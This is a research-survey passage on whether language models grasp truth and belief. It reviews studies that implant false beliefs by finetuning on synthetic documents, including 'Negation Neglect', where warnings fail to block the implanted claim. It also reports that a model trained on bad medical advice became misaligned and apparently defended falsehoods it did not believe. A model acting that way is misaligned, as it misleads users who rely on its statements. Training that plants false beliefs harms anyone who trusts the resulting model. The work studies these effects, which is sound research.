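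The change did spread to related beliefs. A model trained on the documents about exploitation saw the world in general as less good and less safe, which makes sense if it believes that most people try to cheat one another. It also attributed bad intentions to 78 per cent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 per cent for the other models. When a request could be either harmless or harmful, it was just as suspicious of a user whose earlier requests had been generous as of one whose requests had been exploitative. Its belief was persistent and probably unfair, but the model still separated true statements from false ones on other subjects.

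### Real things and invented ones

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found a more worrying side effect. They trained 25 copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim. They then asked the models whether various things were real or fictional, including real things such as the mineral olivine, invented things such as a mineral called orrenite, and things from well-known fiction such as Hogwarts.

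For each thing, the researchers compared how likely the model was to continue with "real" and with "fictional":

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

The researchers averaged p over several versions of the question and subtracted the average for invented things from the average for real ones. They also tested a model they had trained on documents about many false claims, with each claim stated in the prompt before its document.

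| Model | Average p for real things | Average p for invented things | Difference | Average p for famous fictional things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 | 0.002 |
| Trained on one false claim (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 | 0.063 |
| Trained on many claims, each stated in the prompt | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 | 0.009 |

The difference fell from 0.938 to 0.620 after training on a single claim. The whole fall came from the models taking invented things to be real more often, even things that had nothing to do with the claim. That effect on unrelated things could suggest damage to the concept, but the models didn't start to doubt real things. They also still recognised Hogwarts and other famous fictions, so they weren't just more inclined to say "real" about everything.

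The change seems to be in how the models treat names they have never seen before. They had read 10,000 confidently written documents full of invented details, so they may have learned that an unfamiliar name in a serious context usually belongs to something real. Many people would guess that orrenite is a mineral for the same reason. They know it might not exist, but they trust serious-looking names.

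The third row of the table supports this explanation. When each document followed a statement of its claim in the prompt, the model could learn to expect strange things only after such a statement, and it kept more of the original difference between real and invented things. The two methods also differed in other ways, including the mix of training data, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

We can't directly compare Sutradhar and Roger's 0.620 with the 0.94 to 1.00 that Kumar and colleagues reported. Kumar and colleagues measured how often a true statement ranks above a false one. Sutradhar and Roger's figure is the gap between two averages, and it comes from the models' answers rather than from a truth direction. If every real thing scored 0.963 and every invented one scored 0.343, the gap would be 0.620, but the ranking would still be perfect.

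Sutradhar and Roger also converted the models' activations into the words those activations most strongly point towards, and counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false" and "wrong". The original model averaged 0.534 such words when it read a false claim and 0.007 when it read a true one. Models trained on one false claim averaged 0.006 for that claim, but 0.324 for false claims that other models had learned. So each model reacted to its own falsehood as if it were true, and still reacted to other falsehoods as false, though less strongly than the original model did.

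The weaker reaction could come from general damage or from the same increase in trust. The models scored about as well as the original model on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which would be surprising if they had largely lost the distinction between true and false. On balance, this experiment suggests that implanting a falsehood can make a model too trusting. That is a fault in how it judges what is true, and a person who trusts strangers too easily still has the concept of truth.

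### Playing a character from the past

A model can also repeat falsehoods because it is playing a part. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models, mostly Llama 3.3 70B, play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie. For each character, they collected false statements the character would probably have believed, such as that light waves travel through an invisible substance called the aether.

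They compared two ways of training a model to play these characters. The lighter method used 300 questions with answers in the character's voice. The deeper method also trained the model on a written account of the character's outlook and on descriptions of itself as that character. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on bad medical advice, which can make a model harmful even on subjects unrelated to medicine, an effect called emergent misalignment.

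Sturgeon and colleagues scaled the probe readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1, and measured how far training moved the readings for the falsehoods. They also had each model assert a falsehood, challenged it, and asked other questions to see whether it would reason from the falsehood.

| Training | Change in the probe reading | Falsehoods defended when challenged | Falsehoods used in later reasoning |
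|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in a character's voice | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | About +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The lighter training barely changed the readings. The model convincingly claimed to be Darwin but usually gave up his false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character. By contrast, it defended 65 per cent of the true statements that Darwin and the others would have accepted. An actor who says on stage that the sun goes round the earth doesn't misapply the concept of truth, because he doesn't judge the sentence to be true. The same seems to apply to this model, so its false statements aren't good examples of false belief.

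The result of the deeper training is closer to misapplication. The falsehoods moved further towards the true side, and the model became more likely than the original to deny modern discoveries. It was still selective, defending 62 per cent of the falsehoods that the character would have believed but only about 14 per cent of similar ones that the character would have rejected.

The +0.28 for the model trained on bad medical advice comes from a different set of falsehoods, which denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible, so it isn't directly comparable to the +0.05. Readings on ordinary factual falsehoods, such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", moved by only about 0.01. This training therefore mostly changed readings on particular subjects, which fits a set of false beliefs better than it fits a general loss of the difference between true and false.

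However, training on bad medical advice also rotated the model's truth direction. The misaligned model's truth direction was roughly 55 degrees from the original model's (a cosine of about 0.58). For the models with lighter character training, the angle was at most about 35 degrees (a cosine of 0.82 or more). Of the results on role-play and misalignment, this one looks most like damage to the concept of truth.

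But a rotated direction can still separate true from false. For this reason, Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a new probe to each model, and they report AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99 across all three model families they tested. The deeper character training rotated the direction further, to a cosine of about 0.40, but moved the falsehoods less. The angle therefore seems a poor measure of how much a model has lost.

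The misaligned model's behaviour is harder to explain. It defended falsehoods more often than truths (56 per cent compared with 35), while the original model did the reverse. It also often defended plain factual errors, even though its readings for them had hardly changed. If those readings reflect what it believes, it was defending statements it didn't believe. A person who does that may be obstinate or dishonest, but her behaviour isn't evidence that she lacks the concept of truth.

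## Language models tested on "false", "believes" and "knows"

Even if a model's activations separate true statements from false ones, we still have to test how it responds to words like "false", "believes" and "knows". People disregard a story when warned that it is false, accept that a friend believes something untrue, and take "she knows" to imply that she is right. Models do some of these things well in one setting and badly in another that looks almost the same.

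### Training on documents labelled false

In 2026 Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues generated documents reporting that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They added several sentences to the beginning and end of each document, warning that the story was invented and that nobody should believe it. They made similar sets for five other falsehoods, including the claim that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python. They then used synthetic document finetuning to train a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model, on each set.

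The researchers asked 50 questions about each claim, including some meant to catch a model that only parroted it. The table shows how often, on average, the answers treated the claim as true:

| How the model met the claim | Answers that treated it as true |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, but no training on them | 15.3% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
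| Training on the same documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents that also gave the true version, such as the real winner's name | 39.9% |

Training on documents without warnings raised the model's belief in the claim by about 90 percentage points, and adding warnings reduced that increase by only 4 points. Mayne and colleagues call this Negation Neglect. It persisted when they put a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim, and it also appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two other models. In one of these, a smaller Qwen model, belief rose from 12 per cent to more than 97 per cent even when the documents labelled the claim as fiction or gave it a 3 per cent chance of being true.

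Models did learn a negation that was part of the sentence itself. The researchers wrote new documents that negated two claims, with sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". After training, belief was 0 per cent for one claim and 7 per cent for the other, that an invented man was a dentist. The 7 per cent looks more like an association between words than a belief, because the model answered that he was not a dentist when asked directly but still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank.

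Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How language models process negation*, suggest a possible reason for the difference. They found that two smaller models mainly handled a phrase such as "not gas" by building a representation of the whole phrase, one that favours liquids and solids. A model may likewise learn "did not win" as a single unit during training, whereas it has to connect a warning at the top of the page with a later sentence that, taken alone, reports a victory.

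Slocum and colleagues had already found that disclaimers in training documents weakened implanted beliefs only when the claims were egregious, even though a model easily identified the disclaimers when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. An instruction to pretend that the claim was true, however, did stop training from implanting the belief.

### Why the warnings had so little effect

Mayne and colleagues think that training is biased towards solutions on which the claim is true. To test this, they used documents about an eruption of Vesuvius in 2015 that never happened. They first trained a model on the documents, with their warnings, and on 150 questions whose answers denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The model learned to predict the documents and still denied the claim. When they continued training on the documents alone, the model soon began to treat the eruption as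 real.

The first solution predicted new documents of the same kind just as well as the solution that training normally reaches. So a model can predict the documents well without believing the claim, but ordinary training doesn't end with such a model. The researchers don't know where this bias comes from.

In online discussion of the result, some readers objected that a model that ignored labels in its original training would think Harry Potter was real. The researchers replied that many ordinary documents make clear that he is a character in books. They had also trained on equal numbers of documents that asserted a claim and documents that denied it within the sentence, and the model rejected the more egregious claims. Other readers suspected that the result came from the training method, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Varying the size of that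 set made little difference, but nobody has yet ruled out that training the whole model would change the result.

These objections limit the result to a short burst of training on one claim, which is how people implant beliefs in models but not how models acquire most of their beliefs. The 15.3 per cent result suggests that the models understand "false", because a model that had the labelled documents in its prompt mostly rejected the claim. This evidence isn't decisive, since the model already knew that Sheeran hadn't won and might have rejected the story without any label. But models also spotted disclaimers in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, and together these findings make it unlikely that the models lack the concept.

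Training is also very different from reading. A woman who reads a warning can use it to decide what to believe. Training changes a model's parameters so that it predicts the next word better, and never requires the model to judge whether the story is true. If a surgeon could implant a belief in the woman while she read a warning against it, her new belief wouldn't show that she had misunderstood the warning. So in Negation Neglect, it seems that a model can use the idea of falsity when it answers a question, but that this ability doesn't control how training changes the model.

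### Whether people also come to believe denied claims

People, too, are more likely to believe what they have heard before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that repetition raised ratings of truth by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than one of a new statement about 60 per cent of the time. The effect can occur even when people know the relevant facts. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) found that ratings kept rising with up to 27 repetitions.

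If repetition can make people believe even statements they were warned were false, Negation Neglect might be an ordinary human weakness. The best-known evidence is a 2005 study in which Ian Skurnik and colleagues showed people health claims, some labeled false. Over time, people became more likely to remember the false claims as true, apparently because they remembered the claims better than the labels.

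Later evidence mostly suggests the opposite. Ye and colleagues found that repeating a statement lowered its ratings by an average of 0.18 standard deviations when something had indicated during the first exposure that it was false. Feedback and unreliable sources had the strongest effects. Simple "false" labels had no reliable effect on ratings, but that estimate rests on only five results.

Nibat, Trendel and colleagues, in *Familiarity backfire effects?*, compared the effects of repetition and labels in five studies with 4,337 people. In the first, participants rated the accuracy of damaging false stories about well-known companies on a scale from 1 to 4. Stories they hadn't seen before averaged 2.24, and repeated ones 2.40. Repeated stories averaged 2.22 with a "disputed" label and 1.81 with a "false" label. In another study, people saw the label only the first time, which is closer to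 what happened to the models. A "false" label still more than cancelled the effect of repetition, even three days later in a follow-up. Nibat and colleagues point out that some studies that reported labels backfiring, including Skurnik's, had no comparison group without labels.

People usually take a clear warning into account, whereas the warnings hardly affected the trained models. The comparison is uneven, because these people saw a story once or twice and the models went through training designed to implant it. But a person who remembers a claim as true despite a warning has forgotten the warning, and nobody would say she has lost the concept of truth. The same reasoning applies to a model, even though warnings affect it far less.

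### When a user believes something false

Another test measures whether models can report a belief without endorsing it. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) put 1,000 statements, half true, into 13 kinds of question. In one kind, the user writes "I believe that" followed by a statement, then asks "Do I believe that" followed by the same statement. The right answer is yes, whether or not the statement is true. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2 per cent of the time for true statements and 64.4 per cent for false ones. For the older GPT-4, the figures were 93.4 and 22.0 per cent.

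The published version covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since GPT-4o were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. But when the question was about what somebody else, such as Mary, believed, their accuracy was only 1.6 per cent lower for false beliefs. Older models had larger gaps, of 38.6 per cent for the user's beliefs and 15.5 per cent for somebody else's.

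Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that even the best models often don't recognise that someone can believe a falsehood. This overstates the problem for newer models, which acknowledge the false beliefs of a third person, such as Mary, nearly as often as her true ones. They do have trouble when the user says "I believe", but it would be strange if they had a concept of false belief that applied to everyone except the user.

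Nguyen and Salim (2026) offer a better explanation in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*. They call it task confusion, meaning that the model checks whether the statement is true instead of whether the user believes it. In one example, a user supposes that the First Crusade set out to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. When asked whether the user believes this, the model points out that the rulers were Muslim and answers no. In their sample of answers about false beliefs, 25.1 per cent of those that included a fact-check were correct, compared with 75.8 per cent of the rest.

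They then added a reminder that the job was "not fact checking" but answering a question about the user's stated belief. These are the results for "I believe" in six of the ten models they tested:

| Model | True beliefs acknowledged | False beliefs acknowledged | False beliefs acknowledged after the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 25% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
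| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92% | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |

The Qwen models are the newest in the table, and two of them made the mistake most of the time unless they got the reminder. Models did worse when they were instructed to check facts. The wording of the belief also mattered. With "I seriously doubt", models acknowledged the user's doubt more often when the statement was false, as we would expect if they were judging whether the user was right.

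Nguyen and Salim also reduced how much the claim's words influenced a model's answer as the model wrote it. With this change, Llama 3.1 8B acknowledged 71 per cent of false beliefs instead of 59, while its accuracy at judging whether false claims were true fell only from 83 to 80 per cent. The method had little effect on most of the other models and made one worse, so this result doesn't yet explain the mistake in general.

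The evidence from the reminder has a weakness, because the correct answer to all these questions is yes, so a model that treated the reminder as a hint to agree would also improve. Nguyen and Salim moved "Yes" to different places in the list of options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not a preference for agreeing. They suggest testing questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", which would help show whether the models were just agreeing.

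Task confusion is still the most plausible explanation, partly because the question is so odd. Hardly anyone states a belief and immediately asks whether she holds it, so a listener might reasonably assume she wants to know if she is right. The child with the crayon box also answered a question about belief by describing the facts. But changing the task made only a modest difference for her, whereas one sentence is enough to correct most of these models. They seem able to separate what someone believes from what is true, but often don't without a reminder. Since the mistake comes from judging truth when nobody asked for it, it is poor evidence that the models can't think of a claim as false.

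### "Knows" and a model's knowledge of itself

Someone can believe that a museum is open when it is shut, but they can't know that it is open. Suzgun and colleagues also tested whether models understand this, and concluded that the models' grasp was not robust. A person who made the same mistake might have a slightly wrong idea of knowledge. English speakers who have passed an exam say "I just knew I would fail", and they aren't confused about whether they passed.

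The connection between "know" and truth also affects how we should score such tests. The largest gap that Nguyen and Salim found, 50 percentage points, was for "I vaguely remember". But remembering that something happened, like knowing it, seems to require that it did happen. If a user says they vaguely remember that the Holy Land was under Buddhist rule, "no, you don't remember that" is a defensible answer, though Nguyen and Salim count it as wrong.

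Ordinary verbs can suggest that a belief is false even though they don't mean that it is. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) found that people and models were more likely to report a mistaken belief when the story used "thinks". A model could learn this pattern from texts, because writers often use "thinks" for someone who is about to be proved wrong. So some correct answers about false belief may come from the verb rather than from working out what the character saw. The paper also notes earlier findings that models that pass false-belief tasks can fail them after minor changes to the story.

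Stronger models do better but still make mistakes. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reran an older benchmark on recent models, which had to read a conversation and work out who had access to which information. The recent models still did worse than the graduate students who had answered the same questions for the original study.

Davidson gives more weight to whether a thinker can recognise her own mistakes. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) tested models in a game with a teammate. Models that answered without reasoning first were right 99.7 per cent of the time about what the teammate falsely believed and 95.0 per cent about what the teammate knew, but only 61.5 per cent about what they themselves knew.

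Three-year-olds, by contrast, do equally badly with their own earlier beliefs and with other people's. If the models had no idea that a belief could be false, they should have failed with the teammate as well. They may have learned from stories to keep track of characters without treating themselves as one. On the false-belief proposal, the 99.7 per cent is evidence that they have the concept of truth. Davidson would reasonably give more weight to the 61.5 per cent, although not knowing what one knows is different from being unable to see that one was wrong.

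### Moore's paradox

In 1942 the British philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." Both halves could be true, since people forget where they have been. The usual explanation is that anyone who asserts something presents herself as believing it, so the speaker takes back in the second half what she conveyed in the first. The absurdity disappears if she is only reading the sentence aloud. It remains if the first half becomes "It's true that I went to the pictures", because calling something true also conveys that one believes it.

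Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether models detect the absurdity of stating something and then denying that you believe it. They asked 12 models whether 200 statements by a character called Robin made sense, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Overall, the models accepted such sentences less often than a sensible one ("but that's okay") and more often than a contradiction ("but it isn't"). People rank the three in the same order. Rewording the second half mostly didn't make the models accept the sentences more often, so they weren't just recognising a familiar string of words.

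In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment, and Robin adds that she doesn't believe it. This raised acceptance by 40 percentage points on average, or 53 when the models reasoned first. The classroom setting doesn't explain the increase, because acceptance of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", where the first half wasn't on the worksheet, rose only 10 points without reasoning and fell 4 points with it.

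Next, Zheng and colleagues asked whether these judgements came from thinking about Robin. They described 12 situations that differed in what she had seen, what she believed and whether she was making an assertion. In one, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but is too frightened to believe it. The experiment had three steps:

1. For each situation, the model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four things, including Moore's sentence.
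2. Separately, the model read each of the four remarks and rated how likely Robin was to be in each situation.
3. The researchers checked whether the situations the model thought possible after Moore's sentence were those in which it had expected her to say it.

The models' predictions of what someone would say often didn't match their interpretations of what she said. Most of the models predicted that the frightened Robin would say that the walkway wasn't safe, not "It is safe, but I don't believe that it is." But when given that sentence, they judged that she might well be in this situation. Among the situations in which a model didn't predict the sentence, this mismatch occurred in 2 to 34 per cent without reasoning and 27 to 58 per cent with it, depending on the family of models. Only three models had no mismatches without reasoning, and only one had none with it.

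When Moore's sentence came without a context, the models rejected it in about 70 per cent of their reasoning traces by citing the paradox or the principle that sincere assertion implies belief. When the context made the sentence acceptable, they mostly reinterpreted it, for example as a report of someone's notes. They never worked from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly assert. In the walkway case, Claude Haiku 5.5 cited the principle every time, and about half the time it rejected a sentence that Zheng and colleagues consider acceptable there. They conclude that models can identify odd sentences, but don't do so by working out what assertion requires of the speaker.

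The mismatches are weaker evidence for this than they look. Suppose all 12 situations are equally likely, and Robin would say Moore's sentence 3 per cent of the time when frightened and 0.3 per cent of the time in each of the others. By Bayes' theorem, somebody who hears the sentence should think there is about a 48 per cent chance that she is frightened (3 / (3 + 11 × 0.3)). But Zheng and colleagues had to ignore probabilities below cut-offs that ranged from 4 to 15 per cent, because a low rating from a model is often equivalent to zero. A speaker who says something 3 per cent of the time would therefore count as never saying it, and a listener who reasoned perfectly would seem to contradict her.

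Only models took this part of the experiment, so we don't know whether people's judgements about what Robin meant would match their predictions of what she would say. Most people notice that Moore's sentence is odd without considering who might say it, and a philosophy student asked about it would probably name Moore too.

The reasoning traces are better evidence of a learned rule, especially for Haiku and the Qwen models, though a trace may not reflect how a model reached its answer. But the models made an exception for reading aloud, so the rule can't just be that sentences of this form are bad. A thinker who knows that asserting a sentence implies believing it, but that reading it aloud doesn't, already makes some of the inferences that Peacocke and Boghossian would look for. Haiku applied the rule too rigidly when Robin was frightened, which suggests a gap in its understanding of assertion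 rather than of truth. To tell whether a model follows the rule in its own assertions, we would need to check whether it ever tells a user that the museum is open on Mondays and then, when asked what it thinks, says it doesn't believe that.
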